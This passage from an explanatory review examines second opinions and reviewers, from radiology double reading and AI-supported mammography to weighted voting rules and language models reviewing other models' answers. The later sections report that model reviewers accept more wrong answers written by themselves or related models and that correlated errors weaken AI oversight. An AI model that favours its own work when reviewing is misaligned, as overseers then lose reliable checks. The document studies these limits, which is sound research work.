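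If the second reader is wrong on only 2% of cases, the share of reports changed falls to 6.8%, and about 72% of the changes are corrections. Accuracy rises by 3 points, which is the skill gap between the readers. The gain equals the skill gap whenever the second opinion always replaces the first, whether or not the readers' errors are independent. So a high rate of changed reports may reflect a skilled reviewer, or two readers who are often wrong about different things.

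Some studies could check the changes against a later diagnosis. At the paediatric hospital, the second reading was more accurate in 90% of the cases with a final diagnosis. In a study of 4,534 brain and spine scans, 7.7% of the second readings differed in clinically important ways, and the second reading was more accurate in 84% of the cases with a final diagnosis. If that rate applied to all the differences, and the original report was right in the other 16%, second readings would improve accuracy by about 5 percentage points instead of 7.7. This is a rough estimate, because patients who get a definitive diagnosis may not be typical.

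A correct change may also make no difference to the patient. *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* cites a study in which specialists at a cancer centre disagreed with 16% of outside breast imaging reports. They changed the patient's management in 7% of all cases and found additional cancers in 4%. It also cites a study in which a second opinion on breast ultrasound changed management for 33% of 209 patients and found additional cancer in 5%. An extra test that finds no cancer can still be a reasonable precaution, but these figures show why changes in management are a poor measure of how many errors were corrected.

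Greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy either. In the skin study, second opinions raised the rate at which two final diagnoses matched from 54.8% to 64.3%, but accuracy rose by only 3.1 points.

### Radiographers as second readers

Researchers have tested reviewers with less medical training than the first reader in breast screening. Radiographers take the X-ray images, and some also learn to interpret them. In the Dutch study by Duijm and colleagues, two radiographers looked at each examination before the radiologists did. The radiologists didn't see the radiographers' verdicts, so the researchers could calculate what different combinations of readers would have found.

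| Readers | Women referred for tests | Cancers found | Share of all cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,315 | 492 | 63.9% |
| Two radiologists, with consensus | 1,448 | 528 | 68.6% |
| Two radiologists, who also review the radiographers' alarms | 1,570 | 564 | 73.2% |
| One radiologist and two radiographers, every alarm counts | about 2,080 | 579 | 75.2% |
| Two radiologists and two radiographers, every radiographer alarm counts | about 2,160 | 592 | 76.9% |

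Adding a second radiologist found 36 more cancers but led to 133 more referrals, nearly four per extra cancer. Adding the pair of radiographers instead would have found 87 more cancers with about 760 more referrals, nearly nine per extra cancer. The less trained reviewers caught more of what the radiologist had missed, but with many more false alarms.

This doesn't mean that a radiographer reviews as well as a radiologist. There were two radiographers, and every alarm they agreed on counted. The second radiologist could also see the first one's opinion, although they were told to look at the images first. The radiographers' experience ranged from one month to more than ten years, so a more carefully selected group might have done better.

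Having radiologists check the radiographers' alarms prevented most of the unnecessary referrals but also missed many of the cancers. The radiographers flagged 713 examinations that the radiologists had passed. On a second look, the radiologists referred 122 of these women, 36 of whom had cancer. They dismissed the other 591 alarms, but 28 of those women were later found to have cancer, 20 of them before the next screening round. The radiologists, though more qualified, thus overruled the radiographers on 28 of the 64 cancers that only the radiographers had noticed.

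In England, radiologists and radiographers read mammograms almost equally well. *Performance of Radiologists and Radiographers in Double Reading Mammograms* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) compared 224 radiologists and 177 radiographers across 1.4 million examinations. As first readers, radiologists found 7.84 cancers per 1,000 examinations and marked 5.0% of women for recall, while radiographers found 7.53 and marked 5.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant. RSNA's *Trained Radiographers May Be a Solution for the Radiologist Shortage* attributes readers' performance to focused training, external quality checks and experience, not simply to a medical degree.

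Experience mainly affected false alarms. Readers with more than ten years' experience found about as many cancers as those with five years or less, but recalled 4.8% of women, compared with 5.8% for the less experienced group. In this programme, years of experience would be a better guide than profession for choosing a reviewer whose alarms are worth following up. The comparison covers first readings only, so it doesn't show how well either group catches a colleague's mistakes.

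### Computer aids for experienced and inexperienced readers

A reviewer can also be a program, and giving the same program to readers of different skill tests the gap by varying the worker's skill. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2015) did this for CT colonography, a scan of the large bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Ten radiologists new to the technique and sixteen experienced ones read the scans of the same 102 patients. The software marked possible polyps, and the readers decided which marks to believe.

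| Reader and use of the software | Patients with polyps correctly identified | False alarms among patients without polyps |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, no software | 39.1% | 5.9% |
| Inexperienced, marks visible throughout | 53.2% | 12.0% |
| Experienced, no software | 57.5% | 9.0% |
| Experienced, marks visible throughout | 62.1% | 11.7% |
| Experienced, marks shown as a second read | 64.4% | 11.0% |

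The inexperienced readers gained about three times as much sensitivity as the experienced ones when the software's marks were visible throughout, but they still found fewer patients with polyps than the experienced readers did without help. Some of their gain may have come from practice, because they always read the scans alone first and repeated them with the software two months later, whereas the experienced readers worked in random order.

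Using the software for a second read, after an unaided one, is closer to a review than showing its marks from the start. It also worked somewhat better for the experienced readers. Boone and colleagues expect inexperienced readers to benefit at least as much, but had no data on this.

Whether the software helped at all depends on how much worse a missed polyp is than a false alarm. The study's main measure treats finding one more patient with polyps as worth six extra false alarms, a ratio based on a survey of patients and professionals. It also assumes that a quarter of the people screened have polyps. With the marks visible throughout, the inexperienced readers gained 11.2 points on this measure and the experienced ones gained 3.2, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance. If both errors counted equally, the inexperienced readers would gain 0.25 × 14.1 points from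 finding more patients with polyps and lose 0.75 × 6.1 from extra false alarms, so their accuracy would fall by about 1 point.

In some tasks, software has been a better second reader than another radiologist. Geijer and Geijer describe a study of 457 small lung nodules in nine patients, in which one radiologist found 54%, two found 67%, and one with software found 79%. The software had a higher rate of false positives than the radiologists.

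### Replacing one human reader with AI

Breast screening programmes are now testing whether AI can take over some of the second reader's work. The largest completed trial is MASAI, in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1–9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

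The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next round. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading. The difference of about 11 women is enough to show that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers. Epocrates reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups, so the AI didn't increase the rate of false alarms.

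Earlier results from the same trial showed that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Together with the interval cancer rates, these results imply that screening caught about 80% of cancers with AI and 74% without it. They also imply that, per 1,000 women, the AI group had about 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

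MASAI tested a workflow in which AI selected which examinations got a second human reader and also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. The trial therefore can't show how much each use of AI contributed to the improvement, or how often the AI caught something that a radiologist working alone had missed.

A British trial called EDITH should provide a more direct answer. It tests whether software can replace the human second reader, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). The trial costs £10 million and covers nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Recruitment had begun by early December 2026, so there are no results yet.

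### Supervising doctors in training

All of these reviewers judged finished work, or images they could interpret again from scratch. A senior doctor who joins a trainee's ward round can step in while decisions are still being made, so this kind of supervision is the nearest medical equivalent of step-by-step review. Kathleen Finn explains in *Effects of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision*, published in Physician's Weekly, that a growing number of senior doctors in American hospitals had begun joining these rounds on the assumption that closer supervision is better for patients.

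Finn and colleagues tested the assumption in a randomised trial at Massachusetts General Hospital, published in 2018. In random order, each of 22 senior doctors either joined the trainees' rounds for patients already on the ward or stayed away from those rounds but remained available, with every doctor doing both. The trial covered 1,259 patients over nine months.

There were 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with the senior doctor present, compared with 107.6 under the usual, lighter supervision. A 15% reduction would be worth having, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21), so it is still unclear whether closer supervision prevents errors. The trial also had no unsupervised group, and the senior doctors may already have caught the most obvious mistakes under the usual arrangement.

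Closer supervision changed how the trainees worked. First-year doctors spoke for 55 minutes per round instead of 64, and the share who felt autonomous fell from 91% to 72%. Senior doctors rated the quality of care higher when they took part, although the error counts don't clearly support their ratings.

Supervision may also fail to bring a trainee's work up to the supervisor's own standard. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* examined records from one hospital, where medication errors occurred in about 0.1% of operations. Supervised trainees had a much higher risk of error than senior anaesthetists who handled the case themselves. Part of the difference might arise because a supervisor has little time to stop a wrong injection. Some of it may also reflect reporting, since the hospital relied on staff to report errors and a supervisor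 in the room was an extra person who could notice and report them.

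## Combining two verdicts when one reader is better

Whenever two readers disagree, someone has to decide whose verdict to follow. For yes/no questions there is a best way to do this, which Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Each judge's vote gets the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the judge's probability of being right, and the answer with more weight behind it wins.

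A judge's odds of being right are p/(1 − p), which is 9 for a judge who is right 90% of the time and 4 for one who is right 80% of the time. Adding the logarithms of the odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds, which is the correct way to combine independent evidence. So if some judges vote yes and the others no, the rule multiplies the odds on each side and picks the side with the larger product.

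With only two judges, the most accurate way to combine their verdicts is to follow the better one. When they disagree, the better judge's verdict has more weight. A judge who is right 90% of the time therefore gains no accuracy from a partner who is right 80% of the time. Tossing a coin to settle their disagreements would lower the pair's accuracy to 85%.

The weaker judge's verdict still helps show which cases are doubtful. These two judges agree on 74% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 97% of the time. When they disagree, the better judge is right only 69% of the time. A weaker reviewer can therefore be useful if disagreement leads to a further check, such as another test or a third opinion.

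With three judges, the two weaker ones can outvote the best. If the best is right 90% of the time and the others 80%, a majority vote is right 92.8% of the time. If the others are right only 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, and it would be better to follow the best judge alone. The vote helps when the weaker judges' combined odds of being right exceed the best judge's odds of 9. Two judges at 80% have combined odds of 4 × 4 = 16, but two at 70% have combined odds of only about 5.4. The break-even point is 75%, where each has odds of 3.

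Nitzan and Paroush (1984) show in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* that, when both answers are equally likely and equally important to get right, the best judge should decide alone if that judge's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others.

Weights matter more in larger groups. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider two judges who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one good judge alone. A weighted vote that follows the two good judges when they agree, and the majority of the other three when they don't, is right 92.7% of the time.

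### When a weaker second judge can help

The two-judge result assumes that the judges give only a verdict, that their errors are independent, and that each is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no. It also assumes that both answers are equally likely and both errors equally bad. Finally, it requires knowing how accurate each judge is, and Berend and Sapir point out in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability* that this is often unknown.

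A weaker judge can improve on the better judge's verdicts when both report how confident they are. Suppose the better judge is 99% sure on half of the cases and 81% sure on the rest, for an average of 90%. The weaker judge is 95% sure on half and 65% sure on the rest, for an average of 80%. If their confidence is accurate and independent, following whoever is surer gives the right answer 93.5% of the time. The gain over the better judge alone comes entirely from the quarter of cases where the better judge is 81% sure and the weaker one is 95% sure.

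The weaker judge can also help by making a different kind of error. Suppose half of the cases are positive, and the better judge is right on 90% of both kinds. The weaker judge catches only 60% of the positive cases but never raises a false alarm, so it is right 80% of the time overall. Because every alarm from the weaker judge is correct, the combined verdict should be positive whenever it raises one, even if the better judge disagrees. The pair then catches 96% of positive cases with no extra false alarms, and its accuracy rises to 93%.

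It also helps if the judges err on different cases. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, one of three judges is always wrong on any given case, nobody knows which one, and the other two are each right with some probability, say 90%. Each judge is then right only 60% of the time, but the majority is right 81% of the time. Three independent judges at 60% would reach only 65%. The example is artificial, but the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that adding a single AI model to a group of human diagnosticians made the group more accurate, and it attributes the improvement to people and models tending to make different errors.

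### Pairs who share their confidence

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested how much two people gain by talking. Both people saw two brief displays of six striped patches and said which display had a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person chose alone, and if they disagreed, they discussed it until they reached a joint answer. The researchers measured sensitivity, s, by how sharply a person's answers changed with the difference in contrast.

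They compared four models of what a pair can achieve. The last three columns below show the pair's predicted sensitivity divided by that of its better member. A number above 1 means the pair is predicted to do better than either person alone.

| What the pair uses | Sensitivity of the pair | Equal members | Weaker member half as sensitive | Weaker member a quarter as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
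| Verdicts, with a coin toss over disagreements | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Verdicts, and knowledge of who is better | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| What each person saw, and how reliable it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.03 |

In the confidence model, each person effectively reports how large the difference looked compared with the noise in their own vision. Combining the reports adds the two sensitivities, s₁ and s₂, but it also adds two independent sources of noise, which together are √2 times as large as one. The pair's sensitivity is therefore (s₁ + s₂)/√2, so the pair does worse than its better member when the weaker member's sensitivity is less than √2 − 1 times the better member's, or about 41% of it.

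The pair loses accuracy because they give both reports equal weight. If they knew how sensitive each person was, they could give the weaker person's report less weight and would never do worse than the better person alone.

If the better member is right 90% of the time at a given contrast, a partner at the threshold is right about 70% of the time at that contrast. According to the model, a partner who is right 80% of the time would raise the pair's accuracy to about 93%, and one who is right 60% of the time would lower it to about 86%.

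The experiments fit this model best. Fifteen pairs of people with similar sensitivity outperformed their better members. In a second experiment, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to one or both people's displays. Pairs still gained when the noise was equal, but on average they did not when it was unequal. Most of the pairs below the 0.4 ratio did worse than their better member. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 0.60 and an intercept of 0.74, compared with the model's prediction of 0.71 for both.

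In another experiment, people could see each other's choices but couldn't otherwise communicate. They learned the right answer after every trial, so they could find out who was better, but the pairs no longer beat their better members. This is what the two-judge rule predicts. When people could talk but never learned the right answers, pairs again beat their better members.

Bahrami and colleagues advise people with very different sensitivity to rely on the more sensitive person's judgment instead of collaborating. That may be too pessimistic for coworkers who know each other well. In their experiment, the noise changed at random from trial to trial without the participants' knowledge, so the pairs couldn't learn whose confidence to discount.

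Other work supports the basic result. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (2019) found that pairs who communicated by touch beat their better member when the ratio was above 0.4. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, reproduced the benefit without interaction by using people's confidence in their own answers. A reviewer and a worker may therefore not need to discuss their verdicts if both report how sure they are.

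This works only when confidence tracks accuracy. Koriat also found that pairs who rely on confidence do worse than individuals when that confidence is misleading, according to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, more confident general practitioners were more often right about written cases, but confidence had no relation to accuracy when actors played the patients.

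### Groups of doctors and their best member

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues found a similar limit in a 2016 study of breast and skin cancer, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*. They combined more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, taking either the majority's verdict or the most confident doctor's. Groups beat their best doctor only when their members were similarly accurate, and did worse than that doctor when accuracy differed too much. This held for groups of different sizes, whether the best doctor was strong or weak.

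In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) measured the limit for images of the lower spine. Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists had read 300 X-rays, and another 14 had read MRI scans in three sets of 100. They scored each reader by Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. For every group of three, they used 70% of the images to identify the best reader, then compared that reader with the group's majority verdict on the remaining 30%.

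The majority did better than the best reader when the average difference between members was less than about 0.17 on this index, and worse when it was greater. The log-odds rule gives a similar figure. If the best of three independent judges is right 90% of the time, the majority is equally accurate when the other two are each right 75% of the time, which makes the average difference between the three 0.20 on the index. The measured figure may be slightly lower because the readers sometimes made the same mistakes.

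The same people appeared in many groups, so there were too few readers to estimate the limit precisely. The effect also differed by type of image, as the majority verdict in groups with large differences in skill lost specificity on the X-rays but sensitivity on the MRI scans.

Majority voting looked much better when Kurvers and colleagues compared it with the average member instead of the best one. In the X-ray data, all 250 simulated groups of each size had a higher Youden's index than their average member. So a hospital that doesn't know which of its readers is best should combine their verdicts. If it does know, it can use the best reader alone or combine readers of similar skill.

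### Pooled non-specialists and single specialists

*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) seems to contradict this, because groups of non-specialists were more accurate than single specialists. The study used 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform where doctors and medical students submit ranked lists of possible diagnoses. To combine lists, the researchers gave each person's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, then added up the weights for each diagnosis. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three.

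Specialists were right 66.3% of the time on 166 cases in their own specialties. Two non-specialists together were right 77.7% of the time, and nine together were right 85.5%.

But the specialists were only about 2 points more accurate than the non-specialists, who were right on 63.9% of the same kind of cases when working alone. The result agrees with Kurvers and colleagues' finding that groups of similarly skilled people can beat their best member. The gap was much larger in the skin biopsies that Piepkorn and colleagues studied, and there a general pathologist with general pathologists as reviewers still did worse than a specialist alone.

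The scoring also made it easier for pairs to improve. Two people with different ideas can both get their diagnoses into the top three, so a pair can benefit from the weaker member's suggestion without deciding who is right. A doctor who has to choose one treatment can't do this. But groups of nine beat individuals by 19.7 points even when each person gave only one diagnosis and only the group's top choice counted. This is probably because people who are right give the same diagnosis, while people who are wrong give many different ones.

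Both the group and the specialists worked from written cases that someone had already organised. The study doesn't show that non-specialists would do as well with a real patient, where they would have to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order.

### When either reader's alarm counts

Mammography studies usually treat an alarm from either reader as an alarm from the pair. The pair therefore finds at least as many cancers as its better reader and raises at least as many false alarms as its worse one. The weaker reader always has some influence under this rule, unlike in the two-judge case, where the better reader decides every disagreement.

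The rule makes sense because cancer is rare and missing it is much worse than raising a false alarm. *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2023) analysed Norwegian data in which about 8 in 1,000 examinations involved a cancer. Suppose two independent readers each correctly judge 90% of women with cancer and 90% of healthy women. Even when both raise an alarm, the woman is healthy about 62% of the time, so a programme designed only to minimise the number of errors would never recall anyone. Nitzan and Paroush's general formula accounts for this by adding two terms to the weighted vote, one for how likely each answer is beforehand and one for how much it matters to get each answer right.

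Pairs who discuss their decisions may also become more willing to report a problem. In *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion*, pairs looking for changes in pictures were more sensitive than the better member of each pair, but they needed less evidence before reporting a change.

The benefit of a second radiologist varies greatly between pairs. Beam, Sullivan and Layde (1996), in *Effect of human variability on independent double reading in screening mammography*, formed 131 pairs from a national sample of American radiologists. On average, a second reader raised a radiologist's true-positive rate by 8–14% and the false-positive rate by 4–10%. Some radiologists found many more cancers with few extra false alarms, while others found few extra cancers and raised more false alarms. A more experienced partner didn't necessarily help a less experienced radiologist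 find more cancers. Part of the reason may be that an expert who notices the same cancers as the first reader adds no detections. *Double-reading mammograms may not be better*, a news report on the study, says that the benefit depends on how often the two readers agree as well as on their individual error rates.

### Choosing who reads with whom

If some pairs work better than others, a screening programme might improve by choosing its pairs carefully. But it has to use all of its readers, so putting the two best together leaves weaker ones to work with each other. Pairing can change how many of the readers' alarms fall on the same examinations, but not how many alarms each reader raises.

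Suppose two readers each miss 20% of cancers and two others each miss 40%, and their errors are independent. If readers with the same miss rate work together, one pair misses 4% and the other 16%, an average of 10%. If each pair combines a better and a worse reader, both pairs miss 8%, so mixing skill levels finds more cancers.

Pairing readers with similar false-alarm rates produces fewer false alarms. If two readers each flag 2% of healthy women and two others each flag 8%, matched pairs flag an average of 9.66% and mixed pairs flag 9.84%. In both examples, the difference is half the square of the gap between the readers' rates. This difference is smaller for false alarms because radiologists' false-alarm rates are low and fairly close together.

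A test with 50 British readers fits the first half of this. In *Double Reading of Mammograms*, Ayton, Gadala and colleagues (2013) simulated pairs from the readers' verdicts on 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer. Pairing readers of high and low sensitivity raised sensitivity by 3.5% compared with matched pairs. Pairing experienced and inexperienced readers, as the National Health Service recommended, gave a sensitivity of 85.2%, the lowest of the four ways of mixing readers they tried. But these pairs had the fewest false alarms and did best on Youden's index, which weights sensitivity and specificity equally.

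The effect is hard to see in ordinary screening. In a 2023 study of 3.6 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway, Gommers and colleagues sorted readers by how often they found cancer and how often they raised an alarm, then compared six pairing strategies with random pairing. Individual pairs differed greatly. In Norway, pairs flagged more than 103 in 1,000 examinations when both readers raised many alarms, and fewer than 59 when both raised few. But these differences largely cancelled out across a whole programme, and none of the six strategies differed significantly from random pairing. Only two people had read each examination, which left considerable uncertainty about what other pairs would have done.

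In *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024) therefore modeled each reader using the screening records. The chance that a reader flagged an image depended on the reader's general tendency to flag and on how suspicious the image looked. They could then simulate any pair reading any examination. The table gives the share of cancers flagged, followed by the share of healthy women flagged.

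| Who reads the examination | Sweden | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 60.5% / 3.50% | 78.7% / 4.17% | 69.5% / 5.10% |
| A random pair | 68.0% / 4.74% | 85.4% / 5.76% | 80.7% / 8.30% |
| A pair with similar false-alarm rates | 66.8% / 4.50% | 85.4% / 5.51% | 80.3% / 8.03% |
| A pair with similar sensitivity | 64.7% / 4.67% | 81.2% / 5.77% | 78.8% / 8.26% |

Having a second reader matters far more than who that reader is. Matching readers by false-alarm rate reduced false alarms by 3–5% compared with random pairing, or about 3,500 fewer in 1.46 million examinations. Pairs matched by sensitivity missed more cancers, as expected from the arithmetic. The other strategies did no better than random pairing.

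Even the best strategy may miss more cancers than random pairing. In Sweden, pairs with similar false-alarm rates flagged a share of cancers 1.1 percentage points lower than random pairs did. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the programme would miss about 85 more cancers and avoid about 3,600 false alarms.

The second reader's extra alarms are mostly false. For every additional cancer that a random pair flags in the Norwegian simulation, it also flags about 37 more healthy women than a single reader would. Most of these women wouldn't be recalled, because flagged examinations go to a consensus meeting first. The simulation leaves out that meeting, so it shows how much work a pairing strategy would save the people who settle disagreements, but not how many unnecessary recalls it would prevent.

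Programmes could reduce both kinds of error by requiring more than one alarm, but this takes more readers. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (2015), Wolf, Krause and colleagues combined the independent verdicts of several radiologists by majority vote and by two rules that require a set level of support for a recall. Under all three rules, the groups found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did.

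## Shared mistakes and deference to the first answer

The rules for combining verdicts work best when two readers make mistakes on different cases. Reviewers and workers often make mistakes on the same cases because they have learned from similar sources. The reviewer also usually sees the worker's answer before giving a verdict. A skilled reviewer can therefore miss an error by independently making the same mistake, or by deferring to the worker's answer on a question they would have got right alone.

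### How overlap lowers the catch rate

Suppose a worker answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 800 right. A reviewer solves the same questions, gets 900 right, and flags every answer that differs from their own. If their errors are independent, the reviewer is also wrong on 20 of the 200 questions the worker got wrong, and catches the other 180. If all 100 of the reviewer's mistakes fall on questions the worker also got wrong, the reviewer catches only 100.

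| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy if the reviewer changes every flagged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (20 shared) | 90% | 10% | 97% | 90% |
| 60 shared errors | 70% | 5% | 93% | 90% |
| All 100 errors shared | 50% | 0% | 89% | 90% |
| Independent errors, but gives way in half of all disagreements | 45% | 5% | 87% | 85% |

The reviewer's own accuracy is 90% throughout. Overlap between the reviewer's and worker's mistakes makes filtering less effective because the shared mistakes pass review. Overlap makes no difference when the reviewer changes every flagged answer, since the final answer is then always the reviewer's own. Deference lowers accuracy either way. In the last row, the reviewer drops good and bad objections equally often, which halves both rates and the gain from changing answers.

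A positive skill gap limits the damage when the reviewer and worker err on the same questions. If the worker makes 200 errors and the reviewer makes only 100, the reviewer catches at least 100 of the worker's errors. A reviewer who is only as accurate as the worker could make all the same mistakes and catch nothing. Overlap does less harm on open-ended questions, because an error gets past the reviewer only if both also arrive at the same wrong answer.

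### Models that review themselves and their relatives

Lu and colleagues tested how much the relationship between worker and reviewer matters. They used 37 models from seven families, counting versions before and after reasoning training as separate families. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine benchmarks covered Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, two levels of school mathematics, common sense, graduate-level science, and general knowledge of science and of social science. Reviewers reasoned in writing and then gave one verdict on the whole answer, so the experiment doesn't test verdicts on single steps.

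Filtering helped least when models reviewed their own answers, more when they reviewed answers from other models in their family, and most when they reviewed answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers that came from themselves or their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

Part of this pattern probably comes from the skill gap. When a strong model reviews itself, the worker is also strong and its few errors are hard to catch, while the other families include many weaker workers. The experiment in *Verification Mirage* avoids this problem because every model judged the same wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for differences between the models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the reviewer had written it, so hiding the author's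 name is not enough to make self-review impartial.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using 12 smaller models from four families. They converted the solutions into vectors and compared the vectors' directions. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted, and across families the gain from filtering also fell. They recommend choosing a reviewer whose solutions look different from the worker's.

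The newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from reviewing their own solutions. Lu and colleagues suspected that these models already check their work while solving, so they searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". Such phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek-R1, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which did gain something from self-review. The explanation is plausible, but the four families differ in other ways, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

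Comparing Qwen models before and after reasoning training removes some of those differences. The training made the models better at solving problems and at reviewing work by other model families, but they also accepted more of their own errors and benefited less from self-review.

Reviews added more in Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than in questions that depend on recalling facts. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku by confirming that no digit repeats in a row, column or box, which is much easier than filling in the grid. But a reviewer can't check the answer to a social science question without knowing the relevant fact. Gains were also smaller in matrix multiplication, probably because models check a product by calculating it again.

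### Measuring shared mistakes

Two models can agree often just because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore designed a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

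Two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same. The expected agreement is how often the models would agree if they erred independently and their wrong answers fell evenly on the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3, or 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.800 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top choice.

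Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. All nine judges approved more answers from models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model got 51% right on a multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. These approval rates combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how much the catch rate fell.

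Mistakes also become more alike as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency. It also shows that models from different developers can make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links them.

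Some of this trend may come from the questions. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining "errors" may be on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, and good models would agree on both kinds of question. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main cause, but easy questions can have faulty keys too.

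In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the choices of the other 36 to estimate how attractive each wrong answer was. Even after allowing for that attractiveness, pairs shared more mistakes than chance would predict. The study didn't test whether the overlap grows with capability, so it extends Goel and colleagues' work without replicating their trend.

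Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models share mistakes. They compressed the models' answers to open-ended prompts together, as a file archiver would, to measure how much wording and structure the answers shared. The pairs with the least in common had about half as much excess overlap in their mistakes as the pairs with the most. Similarity of meaning, measured with vectors much as Lu and colleagues did, predicted almost nothing once they accounted for capability. Both findings can be true, because Lu and colleagues measured whether a reviewer accepts an error after reading it, while Tieman and Markou measured whether two models make the same error separately.

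Adding reviewers helps little when they share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote.

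### Deferring to a wrong suggestion

Some of the clearest evidence of deference comes from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines their results with the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

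| Experience | Radiologists | Right rating after a right suggestion | Right rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

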